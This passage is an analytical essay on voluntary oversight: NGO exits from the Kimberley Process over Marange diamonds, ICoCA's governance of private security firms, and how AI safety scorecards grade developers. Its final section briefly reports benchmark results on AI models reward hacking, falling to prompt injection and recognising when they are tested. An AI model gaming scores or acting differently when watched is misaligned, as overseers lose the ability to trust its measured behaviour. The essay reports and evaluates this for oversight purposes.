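The argument for leaving was mainly about credibility. Shoppers had more reason to trust the certificate because well-known human rights groups took part in the scheme, and Global Witness thought the certificate no longer deserved that trust. Gooch said the Marange decision had turned the scheme into "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme", and she did not want to be part of the accreditation. Hirschman noticed a similar problem among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters,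 whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount.

Global Witness also had to consider how to spend its time. Annie Dunnebacke, a senior campaigner at the group, told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that it had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and would not be coming back. It wanted governments to legally require companies to check their own supply chains. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already did something similar for certain minerals from Congo and its neighbours by making companies report on their sources to the financial regulator. Global Witness and the Enough Project had both campaigned for that provision, which does not cover diamonds. It appealed to them because the duty fell on companies, so enforcement did not depend on governments punishing one another.

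The World Diamond Council replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". It also pointed out that the scheme had effectively held up legal exports from Marange for two years. That is more than most voluntary schemes have achieved against a government. But the killings went unpunished, and the army was still involved in mining when the halt ended.

The NGOs that stayed were in a less comfortable position. Alan Martin, PAC's research director, said his group agreed with every reason Global Witness had given for leaving, but would stay, push harder for reform while the United States chaired the scheme in 2012, and then decide again. The coalition issued demands that included human rights standards, independent monitoring, publication of all monitoring reports, graduated penalties, a small professional secretariat and an end to decision by consensus. It also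 talked of setting up a stricter certificate with willing governments and companies. This was close to Hirschman's idea of voice backed by a threat of exit.

The industry's reaction suggests that Global Witness's presence had some value. The World Diamond Council asked the group to reconsider, and the Antwerp World Diamond Centre, which represents the city's diamond trade, called on the current and next chairs to bring it back. But in the statements JCK quotes, neither body offered any change to the rules in return.

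Global Witness also told consumers not to buy Marange diamonds, which went further than its campaign in the late 1990s. But shoppers had no way to tell which diamonds came from Marange. Kimberley certificates cover only rough stones, and traders can mix stones from different countries before or after cutting. The industry's system of warranties was supposed to cover the rest of the chain, but nobody independent checked it. Campaigners could still threaten to turn consumers against diamonds in general, as they had when they frightened De Beers in 1999, but a boycott of only the worst source was impractical.

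### After the departures

The results were not very encouraging for either side. The Kimberley Process carried on without Global Witness, and Marange's diamonds stayed on the legal market. The Process did not adopt a new definition or end its consensus rule under the American chairmanship, and PAC waited another five years to carry out its threat.

The coalition boycotted the scheme again in 2016, this time for the whole year, because the United Arab Emirates held the chair and the coalition considered Dubai's controls on incoming diamonds too weak. It returned when the chair changed. The boycott does not seem to have harmed the Emirates' standing in the scheme for long. They chaired it again in 2024, and the Kimberley Process announced that November that they would stay on for 2025 as "custodian chair". The coalition attended the meetings in Dubai that year. A boycott of one country's chairmanship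 is weak because the other governments only have to wait for it to end.

After IMPACT left in 2017, both groups that had begun the campaign against conflict diamonds were outside the Kimberley Process. The remaining NGOs have some results to show for staying. In 2021 the members adopted a declaration on responsible sourcing that recognised many problems besides rebel armies, and the scheme now has a secretariat, as the coalition had demanded in 2011. In its closing remarks at the 2025 annual meeting, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition said the declaration had not changed how the scheme works. It also complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that some members were trying to reduce civil society's role in oversight.

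The same remarks also raise doubts about suspending Zimbabwe, the remedy the watchdogs had wanted. The Kimberley Process banned diamonds from the Central African Republic for about a decade and readmitted the country in November 2024. The coalition now cites that ban as evidence that embargoes without strong accompanying measures are counterproductive, because they encourage smuggling and violence. Suspending Zimbabwe in 2009 would have made the scheme look more serious and reduced the government's revenue. But soldiers in Marange were already selling diamonds to smugglers, so a suspension might not have done much for the villagers digging there.

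### Russian diamonds and the dispute over "state actors"

The argument over state violence changed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia produces around a third of the world's diamonds, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's foreign service. Its stones count as conflict-free under the Kimberley definition because a government is using the money to attack another government. Western members, which had let Zimbabwe's exports resume in 2011, now had a strong reason of their own to want the definition to cover state violence. In its statement, the EU regretted that the scheme had been "prevented from discussing" Russian diamonds. The EU had already banned them in January 2024 through its own sanctions, which did not need Russia's agreement.

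Members had failed to agree on a wider definition in 2019, and another attempt failed in 2022. In May 2025 a group of African diamond-producing countries proposed new wording, and officials spoke of a breakthrough. According to Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*, the coalition saw no breakthrough unless continued talks counted as one.

Delegates considered the new wording at the annual meeting in Dubai that November. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) gives the fullest account. The draft would have extended the definition to violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other "non-state actors", and to systematic or widespread violence outside a war. The chair said thirty countries supported it, including every African country present. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and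 Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by states. Many of the African governments argued that including state violence would violate their sovereignty.

The draft would not have covered Marange, where soldiers and police did the killing. Jaff Napoleon Bamenjo, who then led the coalition, told JCK that leaving out governments would lower standards. But he didn't blame only the governments that wanted the exemption, and the coalition said in its closing remarks that "vetoes came from all sides". His colleague Hans Merket thought the attempt had been hopeless from the start, because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

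Arguably, the critics should have accepted the draft. Rebel movements are less common than when the scheme began, as the African producers' association pointed out, so a definition limited to them covers less and less. Militias and criminal networks now endanger mining communities, and the coalition had spent more than eight years getting the words "systematic or widespread violence" close to agreement. But a certificate that covered everyone except governments would have explicitly exempted the worst abuses at Marange. The coalition's preference probably made little difference to the outcome anyway, because the governments that blocked the draft had their own reasons and votes.

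The Dubai meeting also ended without a chair for 2026. India later took the post, and in November 2026 its ambassador to the UN defended the existing way of working, saying that resource governance succeeds best when it is "voluntary, consensus-based, and nationally led" (News India Times, *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN*, 2026). Later that month the members met in New Delhi to try again. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, told the opening session on 30 November that they needed "a decision on two words", presumably "state actors". They had not reached one by the next day, when IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reported his speech. The scheme has 60 participants, counting the EU as one, and any of them can still block a change.

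## Civil society inside the private security code

NGOs have votes in ICoCA, the association that oversees the code for private security companies, which they never had in the Kimberley Process. The code goes back to the Blackwater shooting in Nisour Square on 16 September 2007. The ICRC's *Private Military Security Companies* collects several accounts of the shooting. A car burst into flames and its occupants died. One witness said the guards had fired a rocket or grenade into it, and others said the guards then shot without provocation at civilians and Iraqi officers who were trying to flee. Some of the guards reportedly said in sworn statements that they had fired on the car because it didn't slow down when they signalled.

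It was unclear who could punish the guards. An order left behind by the American occupation authority shielded contractors from Iraqi courts. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Security Buyer's *Big Interview* with Jamie Williamson, ICoCA's executive director, presents the killings as the turning point that led to the 2010 code. Blackwater, by then renamed Xe Services, was one of the first companies to sign. More than 700 had signed by 2013, but nobody checked what they did afterwards. ICoCA opened that September to do the checking.

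Some NGOs had doubts from the start. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association* (2013) names War on Want and Campaign Against Arms Trade among the groups that set out conditions that February, a few days before the conference in Montreux that drafted ICoCA's rules. They wanted clear language that did not put off key issues, and a complaints mechanism that could "truly ensure remedy". They got neither in full, because the rules left the board to write the detailed procedures later and do not allow ICoCA to order compensation. The rules did, however, give civil society a third of the seats on the board.

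### Eight votes out of twelve

Under ICoCA's *Articles of Association*, every member is a company, a civil society organisation or a government, and each of these three "pillars" elects four of the twelve directors. Civil society members must be non-profits with a record of work on human rights, humanitarian law or the rule of law, and ICoCA looks at their funding and working relationships to judge whether they are independent of the other two pillars.

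A board decision normally needs eight votes, including at least two from each pillar. Any three of the four civil society directors can therefore block a decision, such as a concession to a company, by withholding their votes, even if the other nine directors want it. Getting a decision passed is much harder for them. If all four want ICoCA to order a company to correct its conduct, they still need two votes from governments and two from the industry, so any three industry directors can block the order.

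The general assembly, where all members vote, works similarly. Amending the code requires two-thirds of the votes in each pillar, and changing the certification, monitoring or complaints procedures requires a majority in each. Companies therefore cannot outvote civil society groups, even though they greatly outnumber them in ICoCA.

The rule on field reviews favours those who want action. Any member, including an NGO, may ask for a field review of a company, and the executive director may begin one "unless the Board decides otherwise". Stopping the review would presumably take the usual eight votes, including two from civil society. So three civil society directors could keep a review going, but they could not make the executive director begin one.

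Votes like these would have helped the NGOs in the Kimberley Process over Marange, but governments would hardly have agreed to share power with them there, because more depends on the decisions. The Kimberley Process decides who may legally trade in rough diamonds, whereas the worst ICoCA can do to a company is expel it.

A pillar can also block board decisions by not attending. ICoCA's board could not adopt any resolutions at its April meeting because too few industry directors attended (ICoCA, 2026). One industry director had sent two alternates, who did not count towards the quorum, and the board had to confirm even the minutes of its previous meeting by email. The absences seem accidental, but a pillar could deliberately stay away to delay a decision.

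### What a certificate covers

ICoCA's first instrument is certification. An outside certification body audits a company against a standard that ICoCA's board recognises, such as ISO 18788, an international standard for managing private security operations. The company sends ICoCA the resulting certificate and any further information the board wants about the company's effect on human rights, and publicly declares that it will follow the code. ICoCA then issues its own certificate, valid for three years. ICoCA had approved 15 certification bodies by June 2025, up from eight in 2023 (ICoCA 2026).

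SGA Security, an East African company, has a certificate that runs until September 2028, in which ICoCA (2025) declares that SGA's "systems and policies" fully meet the code's principles. The certificate describes how the company is organised, but guards can ignore even an excellent policy on the use of force. An auditor who knows management systems well may also know little about human rights. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019) examines whether such certificates really secure respect for human rights. ICoCA's answer is that certification also commits a company to monitoring, including in the field.

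Fewer than half of the companies in ICoCA were certified members at the end of October 2025. ICoCA (2025) counted 177 companies, of which 85 were certified members, 22 were transitional members and 70 were affiliates. A transitional member has passed a review of its written policies and promised to get certified by a set date. For example, ICoCA (2024) gave NEC Security Services of Uganda a transitional certificate in August 2024, and the company has until the end of 2026 to get certified. Affiliates have no vote, and under ICoCA's amended *International Code of Conduct* (2024) they never have to seek certification.

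The lower grades bring in companies that would otherwise have no outside oversight, and some of those companies move up. The number of certified companies rose from 66 to 75 in the first half of 2025, and by April 2026 more than half of ICoCA's 189 companies were certified. According to the secretariat, some affiliates stay at a lower grade because they cannot manage an ISO certification or because none of their clients wants one. The danger is that a client sees ICoCA's name on a company's website and doesn't ask which grade the company has.

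A dispute over a Chinese standard shows why the power to recognise standards matters. One of ICoCA's companies asked ICoCA to accept GB/T 42675, China's national standard for security services. In October 2025 the secretariat told the board that the standard overlapped with ISO 18788 by 95 percent, but replaced references to international law and to bodies like ICoCA with Chinese counterparts (ICoCA's board minutes). The differences therefore include much of what makes the code a human rights code. The compliance committee, which includes directors from all three pillars, split five to one, but the minutes don't record which way. The secretariat was to send the board an analysis. If the full board votes on the question, three civil society directors can block the standard.

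### Monitoring, and a visit to North Mara

Monitoring starts with each member company's written assessment of its own performance, which ICoCA keeps confidential. The secretariat compares the assessment with public sources and other information. *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026) also lists site visits and ICoCA's network of civil society groups among the sources used. If the secretariat finds a problem, it first talks to the company. It refers alleged violations to the board, which can set a deadline for corrective action. If the company misses the deadline, the board must start proceedings to suspend it. The board may publish the outcome of a review after consulting those involved, but it doesn't have to.

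Civil society directors may therefore learn things about a company that no outside group could, but they cannot freely publish them because they too have duties of confidentiality. The NGO experts on Kimberley review teams accept much the same trade-off, but an ICoCA director, unlike them, can vote on what happens next.

The most detailed public account of a field review concerns the North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania, which the Canadian company Barrick operates. In April 2024 UN human rights experts sent a communication alleging violations at the mine and mentioned its private security company, a subsidiary of SGA, a certified company. ICoCA interviewed local civil society groups before visiting that December, and during the process it also spoke to guards, mine managers, police and community representatives. It found no credible evidence that SGA had been involved in abuses or was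 breaking the code.

That may well be correct, but ICoCA only has authority over private companies, so the review did not investigate the public security forces at the mine and cannot establish what happened to everyone who was harmed there. SGA and Barrick received the full report and its recommendations, and the public received a summary. Barrick is also an ICoCA observer, which means it has no vote but has declared its support for the code. The annual report praises Barrick's efforts with the local community and says ICoCA will return to the site to document the steps being taken.

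Since then, ICoCA has recertified SGA in October 2025 and held an award ceremony with it in Kenya the following March, as part of a programme that publicises good practice. The secretariat has also sought sponsors for the programme, at about £20,000 for each detailed case study. Promoting a company as a model gives ICoCA a reason not to find fault with it later, though none of this proves that the review was soft. It is reasonable to reward companies that do well, and other companies may copy them.

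### Nine complaints

Anyone who has been harmed, or has reason to believe that a company has broken the code or is about to, can complain to ICoCA. The complaint must contain specific allegations, including harm to particular people, and cannot be a purely contractual or personnel dispute. The secretariat then tells the complainant about grievance procedures that might help, including the company's own. If the complainant believes the company's procedure is unfair, inaccessible or useless, the secretariat reviews it and can discuss changes with the company. The board can recommend mediation or corrective action and can suspend or expel a company that doesn't cooperate, but it cannot award the victim anything.

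Very few people use this procedure. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* lists 48 complaints since 2015, five of them in 2024. In 2025 there were nine, not counting another nine that ICoCA turned away because they weren't about private security companies. ICoCA also reported seven active compliance concerns in 2025 and no terminations of membership. The summary in its annual report has no figures for suspensions or upheld complaints, so readers can't tell whether any of the nine complaints had any result.

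Nine complaints in a year is a small number for 177 companies working in 106 countries, territories and sea areas, many of them violent, and it is probably far lower than the number of people with a grievance. It could also reflect good conduct. ICoCA's companies have chosen to accept oversight and may be better than the rest of the industry, and the secretariat told the board that serious problems are rare at recertification because it monitors companies continuously.

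Some of the obstacles are practical. According to its complaints page, ICoCA's staff speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and it may ask a civil society member for help with other languages. Arabic isn't on the list, although more of ICoCA's companies operate in Iraq than in any other country. The code has relied on websites to publicise companies' own grievance procedures. In October 2025 the secretariat proposed allowing other means, noting that in many countries few people use the internet, and that some security companies prefer not to have a website so as to keep a low profile. A villager who has had trouble with a guard may not know who employs the guard, let alone that the employer belongs to an association in Geneva.

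Confidentiality is harder to judge. ICoCA promises to keep complaints confidential and not to act without the consent of the person concerned, and someone who lives next to an armed guard post has good reason to want that. What happened to Farai Maguwu in Zimbabwe after he briefed the Kimberley monitor shows how much harm a leak can do. But ICoCA could protect complainants' identities and still publish how many complaints it upheld and what it asked companies to change. It has named wider public reporting on monitoring and complaints as a priority, which suggests it accepts at least part of this criticism.

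### Who pays for the oversight

ICoCA's income in 2024 was 1.76 million Swiss francs. Britain, Switzerland and the United States provided 54 percent of it, and company fees provided 39 percent. Companies pay a one-time application fee, then an annual fee based on their revenue.

| Source of income, 2024 | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Fees from companies | 682,345 |
| United Kingdom | 455,235 |
| Switzerland | 378,000 |
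| United States | 108,167 |
| Other | 134,005 |

ICoCA gets part of its income from fees paid by the companies it supervises, so it loses money whenever it expels one. No single company pays enough for this to matter much, but ICoCA still has an interest in growth, which it presents as a sign of success in its annual reports. Government money has drawbacks too. Governments sit on the board and hire private guards themselves, and most of the British contribution was for particular projects. The United States gave about 200,000 francs in 2023 and half as much in 2024, and ICoCA does not list it among its donors for 2025.

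ICoCA also has little money. In 2024 it spent 266,000 francs more than it took in, which cut its reserve by more than half, to 236,000 francs. It had the equivalent of at most ten full-time employees. It spent 77,000 francs on all its travel, including trips to conferences, down from 134,000 the year before. On that budget it can inspect very few sites, and must rely on what companies report and what local groups pass on.

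ICoCA is trying to strengthen those groups. It and several partners share a four-year, €3.5 million project, co-funded by the European Union, that trains NGOs in six countries to document abuses linked to private security and take cases to court. The first workshop, in the Congolese city of Lubumbashi in July 2025, trained 20 people from ten organisations. This could do more for victims than the complaints procedure has, because a court can award damages. But it also means that some of ICoCA's civil society members now work with the association on joint projects, and those members may hesitate to vote against it.

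### Clients as enforcers

If ICoCA can only expel a company, its power depends on how much the company wants to stay, which depends mostly on clients. The secretariat told the board in April 2026 that tendering requirements largely drove the growth in membership, especially in Iraq and Somalia, and that about 90 percent of the demand came from clients. Swiss embassies put ICoCA certification into their contracts. Every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project in which TotalEnergies is a partner, has to be a member.

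For a company that depends on such contracts, ICoCA's decision can matter more than a fine. A watchdog that persuades one large client to require membership brings in all that client's contractors at once, without campaigning against each one. The client doesn't need to know anything about human rights, because it only has to ask for a certificate.

The growth in ICoCA's membership since 2020 supports this. That year, the Swiss government's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct* put membership at 100 companies, compared with the roughly 700 that had signed the code when signing was free. It credited the positive trend to institutions that had begun to make certification a condition for awarding contracts. Membership has nearly doubled since then. Switzerland has gone further than most clients. According to ICoCA, a Swiss law in force since September 2015 makes certification mandatory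 for companies based in the country that provide security services abroad.

The same dependence makes ICoCA weak wherever clients don't care. At the June 2025 board meeting, directors worried about clients who buy only on price. A company working for such clients has no commercial reason to join, and a member that finds membership a burden can leave and keep working for them. In April 2026 the secretariat wanted better oversight of certified companies that subcontract work to smaller firms, because a client that requires a certificate from the main contractor may still get guards from a company ICoCA has never examined. It also admitted that years of trying to recruit more governments had produced limited results. Ten had joined by then, including Belize and Panama in the previous few months.

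A client may also have its own reasons not to scrutinize its guards' conduct. A mining company, for example, may be content with rough methods that keep intruders off its property. According to ICoCA's executive director, even some members of the Voluntary Principles, an initiative on security and human rights for oil and mining companies, fall short of what ICoCA would expect of a client.

Mining and oil companies increasingly want to become observers in ICoCA, which has no formal requirement about their past conduct. When one client applied, some directors' concerns led the board to discuss whether ICoCA needed stricter criteria. The secretariat suggested that applicants first show evidence of commitment, such as a reference to ICoCA in their procurement documents. This rule would be sensible, because otherwise a company could use its observer status to improve its image and go on hiring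 the cheapest guards available.

Civil society directors can sometimes influence clients without a vote. ICoCA's minutes record that one director raised concerns with an observer through the Voluntary Principles, and that the observer then became more involved. They don't record what the observer changed.

### G4S and two other forums

G4S, a British company that was for years one of the world's largest private employers, was among the code's first signatories. The best-known findings against it came from outside the code's own system.

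In November 2013 Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights, a British charity, complained about G4S to the UK National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The guidelines are recommendations on responsible business that governments have endorsed but courts do not enforce. The complaint concerned equipment that G4S supplied and maintained at Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank and at Israeli prisons holding Palestinians, including children.

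In its final statement, published in June 2015, the contact point found that G4S had not met its obligation to address human rights harms linked to it through its business relationships. This made the company's conduct technically inconsistent with the broader duty to respect human rights, but the contact point found no general failure to respect the rights of the people concerned.

The contact point had no power to make G4S end a contract. In 2014, before the findings, G4S indicated that it would not renew its contract with the Israeli prison service, and in December 2016 it agreed to sell its main Israeli business. It gave commercial reasons. Campaigners had been pressing investors and customers to drop G4S for years, and the complaint was probably a small part of that pressure.

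ICoCA was two months old when the charity complained, so it was not a realistic alternative. Even today it would be poorly suited to such a case, because the code deals mainly with how a company and its guards behave, and this complaint was about what a customer did with the company's equipment. The contact point could also publish a reasoned finding against a named company, which ICoCA rarely does. ICoCA's board may issue a public statement about a member, but its normal voting rule requires at least two industry directors to agree.

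The second case was closer to ICoCA's field. On 14 November 2019 Norges Bank, the central bank that manages Norway's government pension fund, announced that it had excluded G4S from the fund because of an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious or systematic human rights violations. It acted on the advice of the fund's Council on Ethics, which had investigated G4S's treatment of migrant workers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Council found that workers had gone into debt to pay recruitment fees, that some received less than the agreed wage, and that the company had taken their passports.

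The code forbids forced labour and limits how long a company may hold its employees' passports. But it was written for "complex environments", meaning places with unrest or weak institutions, and the Gulf states do not obviously qualify, so it may not have applied there. ICoCA might also have treated a guard's complaint about his wages as a personnel dispute. It has since made working conditions one of its main themes, and hopes to deal with the risk of forced labour in Uganda, which it describes as the world's largest exporter of security guards.

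The Norwegian fund didn't need a worker's complaint or G4S's consent. It also didn't have to prove that G4S had broken a rule, because an investor only has to decide whether to keep its shares. The fund named the company and gave its reasons, which other investors could read. But selling the shares ended its say as a shareholder and did not compensate the workers. In 2021 Allied Universal, a privately owned American company, bought G4S and took it off the stock exchange, so stock market investors can no longer put pressure on it directly.

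In June 2025 ICoCA was discussing membership with G4S Ghana, one of the group's national companies. If G4S Ghana joins, it will have to report regularly on its conduct and cooperate with field reviews, which neither the contact point nor the fund could have required.

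## How AI safety scorecards are made and what they can see

ICoCA can require security companies to report on their conduct and can send staff to inspect a site. Nobody who grades AI developers has either power. Graders have to rely on published documents, press reports, tests of models and whatever the companies agree to tell them. They then convert this evidence into letter grades or percentages, and the results depend quite heavily on the method they use.

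### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The broadest of these scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. The institute publishes two editions a year. The July 2026 edition is the fourth since late 2024, and no newer one seems to have appeared by October 2026.

The July edition grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai). The institute chose them mainly for how well their models performed on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

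Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain has six indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. Current harms has nine, including scores on safety benchmarks, the handling of serious incidents and military use. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities) have four each. Information sharing has the remaining ten.

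In April the institute also sent each company 35 questions about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. On 3 June the institute stopped collecting evidence and sent it to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or AI governance.

The reviewers read the evidence for a domain and give each company a single grade from A to F, rather than scoring each of the 37 indicators separately. They grade against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know about. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get its overall score.

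### How Anthropic got 2.66

Anthropic came first, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. Letters are one point apart, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point.

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
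| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, and dividing by six gives 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published score. This is probably because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters. If the reviewers' grades for a domain averaged 2.6, the table would show a C+, but the overall calculation would use 2.6.

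The letter grades also seem to be rounded down, not to the nearest grade. All nine companies have a published score above the average of their letter grades, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would have put some above and some below.

Rounding down matters more for the overall grades. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+, though it is much closer to a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would move up a step. xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would get a D-, and only Mistral (0.33) would fail. So one of the institute's main findings, that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, depends on rounding down. That is a legitimate choice, but the institute isn't entirely consistent. It gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text.

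### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues gave themselves much less discretion when they scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments. They used thirty yes-or-no indicators worded like the commitments. They considered only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and journalism. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

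The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported on what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

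The security of model weights is the clearest example, with an average score of 17 percent, the lowest of any commitment. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its weights. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have security reasons for saying little, but they point out that for each of the three points for weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without risk.

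Even the 17 percent is uncertain, because the paper's text and detailed table disagree. The text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the companies with zero for weight security, but the table shows it with full marks and puts the average at 23 percent. The overall average of 53 percent matches the table. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusions, and readers can find it only because the researchers published every score.

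A point can be as misleading as a zero. The highest average, 92 percent, was for watermarking, which means marking sounds and images so people can tell an AI made them, but companies whose models produce neither got these points automatically. In contrast, companies that hardly develop models could get zero for failing to describe how they protect model weights. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers chose to credit a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

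### Sixty-five criteria for a safety framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked what the safety frameworks commit companies to do. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and covered the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. They looked only at the frameworks, not at research papers or the reports that companies publish with each new model.

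The 65 criteria come from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, where risk management is much older. They fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how well a company's framework describes the way it identifies risks, how it decides that a risk has become too great, what it will do to reduce the risk, and who inside the company is responsible. On each criterion, a framework scores from 0 percent, if it doesn't mention the matter, to 100 percent, and a firm commitment such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

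One criterion, for example, is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it is willing to accept, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18.

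Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say that the low scores may be natural, which partly concedes the fair objection that a young industry shouldn't be expected to match the standards of nuclear power. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The gap was largest in governance, where copying would yield 75 percent against a median of 20. Most of the frameworks put no senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Neither practice requires new science, and other industries worked out how to do both long ago.

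SaferAI has also published ratings of companies' risk management since 2024. It based the early ratings on all of a company's public documents, but later used only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones, and partly because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated.

The AI Safety Index borrows from SaferAI. Its four indicators on safety frameworks match SaferAI's four groups of criteria, and SaferAI supplied evidence for them, although the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers did the grading. Both rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. This agreement gives the ranking some support, but less than if the two had used different criteria and evidence.

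### Promises, disclosure and conduct

| | AI Safety Index | White House scoring | Framework assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Questions | 37 indicators | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Evidence | Public documents, press, benchmarks, survey | What companies published about themselves | Safety frameworks only |
| Who graded | Seven outside reviewers | The researchers | The researchers |
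| Highest | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F (0.33) | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

Google got 77 percent for the White House commitments and 20 percent for its safety framework, but the two scores are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, and Google had published a lot about what it does. Stelling and colleagues measured the promise itself, and Google's framework leaves the company a good deal of discretion about what it will do in future. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also measures disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index's score does not measure a model's quality.

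A high score for a promise doesn't mean the promise is good. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch anything, and for hiring an auditor who might be incompetent. They also assumed that companies would do what their frameworks said. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety tests, but it released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber abilities when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer included them.

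People mostly want to know about companies' conduct, which is harder to grade from outside than their promises or disclosure. The Index tries to cover all three. It covers conduct mainly in the domain on current harms, where reviewers see how models performed on benchmarks run by Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and others.

Gray Swan, a start-up, goes further and tests only how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's first results, from 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 percent of the time. Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model is reading. Another Google model,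 Gemini 4 Argon, did best on this test, with attackers compromising it 2.3 percent of the time.

Tests like these have the great advantage of not depending on the developer's permission or honesty. But most of the promises are about how companies will behave, and these tests only measure how models do. No benchmark can show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model while its rivals released theirs. Some models can also recognise a test, which is a problem here too. Gray Swan has its own industry connection, having developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models Gray Swan tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and Nvidia's model did worst of all on prompt injection, at 94.3 percent.

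### Companies supply most of the evidence

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just hasn't disclosed what it does. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It therefore chose indicators for which some meaningful evidence exists. It left out spending on the security of model weights, for example, because companies so rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues kept their questions on weight security and gave most companies zero. A zero puts some pressure on a company to explain itself, but it can also suggest that the company has done something wrong.

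The survey fills some of the gaps, sometimes with answers that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It was also the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a new model. It said its staff had been using the model widely for some time before the testing finished. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. Eight companies disclosed nothing about this timing and received no such recommendation, though some of them may do the same or worse.

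Other answers are harder to use. The Index records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice, based on Anthropic's own survey response. The institute can publish such an answer and hope that an employee or a journalist will contradict it if it is false. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it faced no penalty beyond whatever the reviewers chose to deduct.

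A company can also get a lower grade for disclosing little than for documented misconduct. In the governance category, reviewers had very little information about Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, and gave all three an F. They gave Alibaba Cloud a D-, although they noted that it had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault. This may be the right way to get companies to publish their policies, but it makes the grades a poor guide to where an employee would be safest raising a concern.

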